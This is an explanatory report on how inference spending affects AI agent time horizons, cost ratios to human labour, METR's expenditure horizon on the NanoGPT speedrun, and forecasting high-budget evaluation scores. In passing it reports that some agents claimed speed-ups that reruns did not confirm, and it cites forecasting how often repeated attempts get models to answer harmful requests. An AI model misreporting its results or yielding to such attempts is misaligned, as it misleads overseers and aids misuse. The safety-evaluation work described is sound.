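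## Are longer time horizons being bought with rising spending?

Token budgets in the largest tests have grown from a few million to a billion, but the time horizon formula doesn't include the cost of those tokens. If new models reach longer horizons mainly because more is spent on running them, the systems behind the trend could be too expensive to use in place of people.

The answer depends on whether the cost ratio, the AI's cost as a share of the human's, is rising. Total spending can't show this, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

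The starting ratio of AI cost to human cost matters as much as its trend. If horizons double every four months, the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three months, and human cost is proportional to task length, the ratio doubles every year. An AI that starts at 50% of human cost matches it after one year, while one that starts at 3% takes about five years.

### Ord's hourly cost

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) makes the case that spending explains part of the trend in time horizons. Since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Developers have made models far more efficient, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of peak performance was still growing exponentially.

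Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing what it spends on a task at its 50% horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes humans two hours costs $10 per hour, however long the agent itself takes.

Ord asked METR for its cost data, but METR explained that its total spending would be misleading, because it wants each model's best possible score and keeps spending until the score levels off, sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results, which plots time horizon against spending for several agents and for humans.

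Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each agent, Ord drew the cheapest such line that still touched its curve. The point where they touch is the agent's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. If H(c) is the horizon with a budget of c, the sweet spot is where

(c / H) · dH/dc = 1

At that point, 1% more money lengthens the horizon by 1%. Extra money lengthens the horizon more than proportionally below that budget and less than proportionally above it. Ord put the saturation point, where the plateau begins, at the budget where the left side has fallen to 0.1, which means that 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord calls the choice of 0.1 somewhat arbitrary.

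| | Lowest hourly cost Ord gives | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | not given |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

At these rates, GPT-5 needs a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, which is 24 times as much money for a horizon 2.7 times as long.

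Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that unsustainable growth in inference compute was partly driving METR's trend. If so, practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind that trend.

Ord also warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, and said he would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 per hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24, both well below the cost of a human. o3's best rate would still be 20 times Grok 4's, so differences between agents would remain. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a similar correlation across more models.

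The chart is weaker evidence that hourly cost has risen over time. Ord compared hourly cost with horizon length, not release date, and Grok 4 had the same best hourly rate as the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5. In February 2026, Ord described the result more cautiously as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

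Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, made the argument mentioned earlier that only a rising cost ratio should count as inference scaling, not the extra compute that larger tasks need.

Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to grow at first roughly in proportion to task length, as a person's do. Beyond some length, each further increase takes disproportionately more compute. A better model might extend the proportional range, letting it do longer tasks at the same cost relative to a person's. Or it might make better use of very large budgets, so that its new abilities appear only as spending approaches the human cost. This second kind of progress cannot continue for long before people become cheaper than the agent.

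Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data. He only suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the affordable kind, with the olympiad gold medals as an exception.

He also expects a middle range in work that is easy to check, where spending eight times as much might double the horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. An AI that starts at 3% of human cost could lengthen its horizon almost sixfold before it cost as much as a person.

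The experimental systems fit the unaffordable kind better than METR's models do. Running o3-preview on an ARC puzzle cost an estimated 5 to 900 times what a person would be paid to solve it, though the puzzles had not become larger. On fixed benchmarks, where the human cost stays the same, record-holding models also cost more to run each year. Ord's concern is therefore well founded for some benchmark records, but it could still be wrong for time horizons, which rise because models complete longer tasks.

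In a reply to Greenblatt under a forum copy of the Redwood Research post, Ord pointed out that agents on METR's chart did even better at small budgets than Greenblatt had supposed. Some horizons seemed to grow as the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget made them 32 times as long. But newer models were not always cheaper for a given horizon, since o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 on small token budgets. Ord added that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive per hour even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. He agreed with Greenblatt that some inference scaling is harmless and some is problematic, but was not sure that Greenblatt had found the right way to tell them apart.

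Greenblatt answered, and Ord agreed, that METR's curves do not show the best an agent can do with a small budget, because they come from cutting short runs in which agents were working with a large one. Last-minute submissions can therefore exaggerate the cost of reaching the plateau. They can also make the early part of the curve too steep, so the fifth-power growth that Ord cited in Greenblatt's favour is doubtful too.

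### A direct measurement of cost ratios

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons. The reply linked to a more detailed analysis of METR's data, published on the same blog in 2026. Greenblatt's ideas inspired that analysis, and Ord commented on a draft.

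It estimates the cost of each attempt from the number of tokens used and the model's price, then divides that by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. For each model, it uses the successful attempts on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. For a two-hour horizon, that means tasks of 95 to 155 minutes.

The median cost ratio was about 3% for the leading models of the time, and it did not trend upward as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Total cost per task rose only about as fast as task length.

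The reanalysis also estimates an affordable time horizon, the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. It calculates that chance as

P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is within the cap, given success)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap. Its chance of an affordable success is 54%, so two hours is within its affordable horizon. If it completes 55% of three-hour tasks and 90% of those successes also cost less than the cap, its chance of an affordable success is 49.5%, so three hours is just beyond that horizon.

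From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. At Ord's rate of $120 per hour for human work, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour the task would take a person. For 80% horizons, the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

The difference between doubling times of 3.0 and 3.3 months is small. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by 16 and the slower one by about 12. A cap also shortens the horizon at any given date. However, tighter caps shortened it only modestly for Claude Opus 4, the reanalysis's detailed example. If a cap shortened every model's horizon by a quarter, affordable systems would trail the headline trend by about six weeks at a doubling time of 3.2 months.

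The doubling times are similar partly because the trend follows the best model available at each date. A tight cap can therefore exclude an expensive model without changing the slope, provided a cheaper model of similar ability exists. This is a reasonable rule for forecasting, because a customer would make the same substitution.

### Why the estimates for GPT-5 differ so much

By Ord's method, GPT-5 costs $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, or about 86 cents per hour for a 90-minute task.

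Most of the disagreement comes from how METR calculates a horizon. It fits one curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length, so successes on four-hour or eight-hour tasks lengthen the 50% horizon even if that horizon is only two hours. Those long successes are also the most expensive. At higher budgets, the agent has already finished most of the shorter tasks it can do, so the remaining gains come from long ones. In the reanalysis, GPT-5's horizon rose from about two hours to about three and a half after the budget passed $10, mostly because of successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours.

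Ord divides the budget needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon. Suppose an agent spends $2 on each two-hour task it completes, but needs a $10 budget to finish the four-hour tasks that raise its fitted horizon to two hours. Ord's method gives $10 / 2, or $5 per hour, although the completed two-hour tasks cost only $1 per hour. According to the reanalysis, the method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon.

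The prices account for more of the gap. The reanalysis applied a simplified version of Ord's method to a range of models, using estimates of each model's own price, and got costs of $5 to $59 per hour, at most half the human rate. So the claim that some agents cost more than people depends on the o1 prices, as Ord suspected it might.

These figures were still 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. If the method overstated every model's cost by the same factor, the trend would still hold. But the errors vary sevenfold between models, so a ranking based on a handful of agents could easily be wrong.

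Ord's number is still useful as a rough estimate of the spending limit an evaluator has to set to reproduce METR's headline horizon. A company that set a $2 limit for GPT-5 would get many two-hour tasks done but would lose most of the successes on very long ones. But most attempts at shorter tasks finish well below the limit, and the company pays only for the tokens they use.

### How reliable is the 3% figure?

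The main weakness of the reanalysis is that it measures only the cost of successes. At the 50% horizon an agent fails half the time, and the tasks it fails may be those that would have cost the most to complete. Among successes, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, probably because agents complete only the cheaper long tasks.

Including failed attempts raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. Ratios also stayed below 1 at the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed, though o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there. These checks make it unlikely that failures hide a rising trend, but they don't measure what the failed tasks would have cost to finish.

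A low ratio of AI cost to human cost makes automation possible but doesn't guarantee much of a saving, because an employer also has to find and redo the failures. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task, the AI costs $3, checking its work costs $20 and half the attempts fail. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost per task is $3 + $20 + $50 = $73. Making the AI free would save another $3, while halving the cost of checking would save $10. If the AI cost $30 instead, the total would be $100, leaving no saving.

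The token prices are also estimates. METR's data give only a total token count for each attempt, so the reanalysis multiplied it by the average of the prices for reading and writing on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models. OpenRouter lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 at twice Anthropic's own price. Weighting the two prices equally probably overstates costs too, because agents mostly reread earlier text, which is cheaper than writing. The reanalysis checked this method against the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable. An error that affects all models equally would change the 3% but not the trend.

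METR also used different scaffolds for different models, and the reanalysis had no data that held the scaffold fixed. But these differences could hide a rising trend only if they made recent models look several times cheaper relative to older ones.

A more serious problem for employers is that METR's human times come from people who are new to the work. If the 5- to 18-fold gap in speed between METR's contractors and its own staff applied here, an AI that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as an experienced employee at the same hourly wage. The AI would still be cheaper, but its cost could rise much less before it lost that advantage.

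Costs may also grow faster than task length when the task is not clearly specified. A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that an engineer spends most of a four-hour task working out what to build, using knowledge of the product, users and company, and that an AI without this knowledge tries many more wrong approaches. The commenter gave no data, but the argument fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

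David Rein of METR expressed a similar view of costs in an interview recorded in September 2025 and published as AXRP's *47* (2026). He said that a budget of about 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than hiring an expert for the longer tasks. An expert paid $120 per hour costs $960 for an eight-hour task, so the whole token budget would have to cost no more than $96. That would be 40% of the human cost of a two-hour task, but few successful attempts at such a task would use the whole budget. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive, however, as models learned to make better use of inference compute.

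### Evidence from newer models

The reanalysis is least certain at the long horizons that newer models have reached. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the cost ratio would depend on tasks of about 9.5 to 15.5 hours. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 long tasks, and only some of them can fall in that range.

METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. It tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, and estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour.

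According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 each, starting from a record that people had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

At $2,500 per percentage point, Opus 4.8's improvement would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. If the model spent its whole $10,000, it cost about 2.7 times as much as the human labour, a ratio 90 times the 3% from METR's ordinary tasks. The exact ratio means little because it comes from one contest and a rough human estimate, but the contrast is still informative. The structure of the tasks helps explain it. An agent on an ordinary METR task can stop when its work passes, while in the speedrun it can always look for another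 improvement, and each one is harder to find than the last. Greenblatt had named easy-to-check software optimisation as an area where agents can keep spending for diminishing returns.

No comparable cost ratio is available for the week-long horizons METR measured in late 2026. At $120 per hour, a 40-hour task costs $4,800 in wages. In the earlier illustration, such a task needs 26 to 80 million tokens. If every token were billed at GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million, the task would cost $1,300 to $4,000, or 27% to 83% of the human cost. But attempts that used the full 50 million tokens in AISI's security tests cost at most $1.20 per million, because most of those tokens were text being reread, which is billed at a lower price. At $1.20 per million, the ratio would be about 2% or less. To narrow the range, METR would have to publish either how many tokens the agents read and wrote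 or what each attempt cost.

Horizons kept growing in 2026, but this does not settle the dispute either. In Tremlett and Ord, Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, and said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending. A test that doesn't penalise cost would not show the problem Ord was worried about.

### How far behind the trend affordable systems would be

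If cost ratios have stayed near 3%, METR's trend already describes affordable systems, at least for tidy software tasks, and forecasters would not need to add a delay for prices to fall. Customers can buy most of the models it follows, and Kinniment and colleagues also tested public models in November 2026. The evidence supports this reading for horizons of up to several hours, because the reanalysis measures task costs directly and Ord's method does not.

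Even if Ord's highest figure were right, the delay would be fairly short at first. o3 at $350 per hour would need to become 2.9 times cheaper to match a person at $120. Epoch AI criticised Ord for comparing only models that were the best available at release, which ignores later price falls for the same ability. It estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. At those rates, o3's performance would cost the same as a person in six to eight months.

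Ord's larger claim was that the lag would keep growing, which requires each new record to start at a higher cost ratio than the last. If the starting ratio tripled every year, each year's record would take six to eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The reanalysis found no such rise on METR's tasks. A rising ratio is much more plausible for the olympiad results and for open-ended work such as the speedrun, so a forecaster should allow time for costs to fall in those cases.

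A cost ratio above 1 is also not always a reason to wait. Ben West, who co-led METR's original time horizon study, pointed out in the discussion with Ord that assuming a constant hourly wage implies that a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which West thought implausible. A company might pay more for an AI's work than the wages it replaces if few people can do a long and difficult task, or if the company needs it done in a day. The price at which people start using such a system would then depend on the value of the result as well as the wage.

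## What can an evaluator predict from an expensive run?

A successful expensive run shows that people with the same model and enough money can get such a result now. A failure on a small budget is less informative, because the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising at the end of the budget as a lower bound on the model's ability. According to McFadyen and colleagues, scores at high budgets show what well-funded users could achieve, and scores at low budgets show what everyone else could, including people with little money who want to misuse the model.

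An expensive success can also be an early warning, since cheaper models matched several past results within a year. To forecast from it, an evaluator first has to decide which feature of the curve to measure.

### Summarising a score curve

In July 2026 METR compared ways of reducing score curves to a single number. The best choice depends on the shape of the curves. In this invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

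| Spending per task | Tasks solved by Agent A | Tasks solved by Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 | 20 |
| $10 | 50 | 45 |
| $100 | 65 | 70 |
| $1,000 | 67 | 85 |

Most evaluators report the score at a fixed budget. At $10 per task, A leads by five tasks, but at $1,000, B leads by 18. If both curves had flattened by $10, the choice of budget would hardly matter. A small budget can be useful when models would otherwise solve nearly everything. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some security tests because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

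Price studies fix the score and compare the spending needed to reach it. A needs $10 to solve 50 tasks, and B needs about $16, if its score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending. To solve 80 tasks, B needs about $460, and A doesn't reach 80 at any amount in the table. This measure works well if each new model is just a cheaper version of the last. METR sees some reason to believe that new models instead reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price.

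To predict what a larger budget would achieve, an evaluator needs to know the returns to spending, meaning how steeply the curve is rising. Between $100 and $1,000, A gains two tasks and B gains 15. Many curves are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Others follow a power law, in which each 1% increase in spending raises the score by the same percentage. METR warns that some curves may follow no consistent pattern.

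The expenditure horizon compares an agent with people who have the same amount of money. It is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% they cut from a program's running time, while an agent finds a 1% cut for $400 and then nothing more. The agent's score curve, s_A, is at least as high as the human curve, s_H, on any budget from $400 to $2,500, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. A company would do best to spend $400 on the agent and the rest of its money on people, which saves $2,100 compared with using people alone.

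Running the agent a second time would probably not produce another 1%. According to METR, an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, while people can go on to find harder ones.

The expenditure horizon is undefined once agents beat people at every budget, because the agent and human curves never cross. It is also unstable when the curves have similar slopes, since a small error then moves the crossing point a long way.

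### The NanoGPT study

METR first measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour per 1% improvement rests on two sources. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. An AI judge also read the code changes behind the records and estimated 10 hours per 1%. The judge's figures for the contributors' six records were too low, so METR multiplied all the judge's figures by 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 per hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded up.

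The six agents started from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 graphics chips, five days and up to $10,000 for both experiments and tokens. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The reruns did not confirm any of the progress that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported.

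Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, $3,300. At that budget, it had improved the record by about 1.3%, as much as people would have for the same money. The remaining $6,700 of its run raised the improvement only to about 1.5%. If each further tripling of the budget added the same amount, going from $10,000 to $100,000 would add less than half a percentage point. An evaluator could therefore predict from the expensive run that spending much more on this model, with this software, would not have made it competitive with people on large budgets.

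The horizon itself depends heavily on the estimated price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the estimated human cost tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest estimate GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out earlier research and time spent discussing ideas. If so, the true horizons are longer. The $14,400 figure exceeds the run's spending limit, so it seems to assume that the model would have found almost nothing more beyond that limit.

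Some of the measured improvement would not have been useful. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected idea, stopping training as soon as the model reached the target, might not work reliably.

METR had also tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, but did not use those runs as evidence because the models seemed to have memorized later records. The results from record 78 also soon became dated. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so other public models may already have had longer horizons.

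### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Large tests cost a lot, so evaluators would like to estimate high-budget scores from cheap runs. AISI lists this as an open question. The simplest method is to assume that the curve is log-linear:

s(x) = a + b · log₁₀(x)

Suppose an agent scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million. Then b is 10 points per tenfold increase, and the formula predicts 60% at 100 million tokens and 70% at a billion.

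Whether this works depends on the individual tasks. According to AISI, the curves are smooth because each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach. If the test in the example has 100 tasks, the agent needed between 1 million and 10 million tokens to solve ten of them. The formula predicts that it will solve another ten with 10 million to 100 million. If the agent has the skill for only two more, its score will stop at 52%, even with a billion tokens.

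METR quotes results for AlphaCode, an older programming system that made many attempts at each problem. It solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt each, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two results would have predicted the third quite well.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) has a counterexample from competitive programming. A model that repeatedly checked and refined its answer scored about 34% with 60,000 tokens and 49% with 160,000. A straight line through those results, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, predicts 66% at 500,000 tokens and an impossible 108% at 7.6 million. The model scored about 55% at 500,000 tokens and then levelled off. Its score rose further when the researchers combined refinement with parallel attempts, so the plateau was partly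 a limit of the method.

McFadyen and colleagues check for a plateau by measuring how much the last doubling of the budget added, expressed as points per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

They count a curve as level if g is below one point. If a score rises from 51.8% at 50 million tokens to 52.0% at 100 million, g is 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7. The drawback is that the evaluator can find the plateau only by paying for runs long enough to reach it.

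Old models are a poor guide to where a new model's performance will level off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period it covers, but that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

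Forecasts for repeated attempts are more accurate when they use results on individual problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested several forecasting methods on mathematics, programming and attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each problem, but in their main comparison each method could use only 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 problems, to predict pass@k for much larger values of k.

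A common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of k and the success rate. It did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. The most accurate method estimated how the chance of success p varies between problems, using a family of curves called beta distributions, and then averaged the pass@k formula over them:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems

For one such distribution, with an average p of 10%, the success rate with k attempts is k / (k + 9). That gives 10% with one attempt, 53% with ten and 92% with a hundred. The straight-line method, fitted to the first two figures, would predict 277% for a hundred attempts. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend using more of the attempts on the hardest problems, because those problems largely determine the success rate at high k.

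Their method assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to an agent that learns from its mistakes during one long run. Jorgensen and colleagues have tested ways to predict the results of long runs with fewer tokens. Twenty runs of at most 1 million tokens each (at most 20 million in total) were enough to tell successive model generations apart, while the full evaluation needed five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks (up to 26.75 billion in total). However, telling which model is better is easier than predicting a model's score at 50 million tokens.

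An evaluator can also save money by stopping runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained a program to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would succeed. On three benchmarks, using these predictions to stop runs saved a modest 13% to 26% of steps with agents the program had not been trained on. The program might wrongly predict failure for a new model that can recover from mistakes that older agents could not.

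*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the already known score of a model trained with more. The forecasts were useful when the lower-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the other model's training compute, which gives a rough limit on how far such forecasts can reach. AISI is still developing methods to forecast expensive agent runs.

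### METR's forecast for April 2026

Evaluators can also use time horizons to forecast the abilities of models that do not exist yet. In November 2025, after testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an upper bound on the time horizons OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months. It resampled its data many times. From each sample, it estimated the model's current horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing, then projected the horizon forward at that rate. The upper bound for each date was the value that 97.5% of the projections fell below.

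METR also moved the starting date back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house for some time before the release. The resulting bound was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

By mid-April, METR had published horizons for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. It first warned on 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that none of the OpenAI models it had measured by then had a horizon above 16 hours. Their horizons were therefore probably below the bound, or at most about two and a half hours above it.

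Other parts of the forecast are harder to check. METR had not measured GPT-5.5 as of 8 May. It also publishes horizons only for public models, while the bound was meant to cover models that OpenAI used internally. METR changed its measurements during the forecast period, too. In January it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which tended to lengthen newer models' horizons, and in March it made a correction that shortened them.

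A bound set at the 97.5th percentile should nearly always hold, so even a clear success would be weak evidence that the method works. The same bound would probably have been too low as a forecast for the whole industry, because the early version of Mythos Preview seems to have had a horizon of roughly 16 hours or more. METR had warned that its forecast assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute.

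### From benchmarks to ordinary work

In the same November report, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the real world. AISI calls scores from limited budgets lower bounds. These claims are compatible because a larger budget may raise an agent's score on the same test, but ordinary work is usually messier than the test.

METR's examples are agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. METR also found that in early 2025, when agents already had horizons of about an hour, AI made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive, even on short tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since, so these cases do not show how large the gap is now. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable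 tasks.

The upper bound is not strict, because METR's tests measure agents working alone. A skilled person working with an agent may do better than either could separately.

Another reason for the gap is that ordinary users often need a system to be right every time. Time horizons are much shorter when METR requires a higher success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% but about 30 minutes at 80%. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. More spending will not always make a model more reliable. AISI found that extra tokens help little where an agent gets weak feedback or none, as on HealthBench.

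Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent with an independent 97% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 98% of the time. METR suggests that evaluators could report a success rate p as −log₁₀(1 − p), which counts the "nines". A success rate of 97% scores 1.5 on this scale and 99.9% scores 3. This makes improvements near 100% easier to see than they are in percentages.

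### Allowing for higher spending in safety policies

Users may later spend more on each task than a developer's safety testers did. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed part of this problem. It required a full assessment if a new model improved on risk-related tests by an amount equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective training compute. The assessment included testing whether capable users could get the model to do harmful things with better prompts or scaffolds.

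More inference compute could bring a similar gain without a new model. MIRI estimates that it takes about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in inference compute. AISI's security tests covered a twentyfold range, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the trade-off varies between tasks and extra tokens stop helping once a model's performance plateaus.

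METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed for future gains by also judging what OpenAI might achieve within six months. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also judged the risks against a time horizon of up to 20 hours, well above its forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes, and concluded that even 20 hours was below the level needed for the catastrophic risks it was considering. That margin could cover moderate gains from higher spending, but not one as large as the sevenfold gain AISI found for its best models on security tasks. A sevenfold gain would raise the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR measured to about 19 hours, before any further progress in the models.
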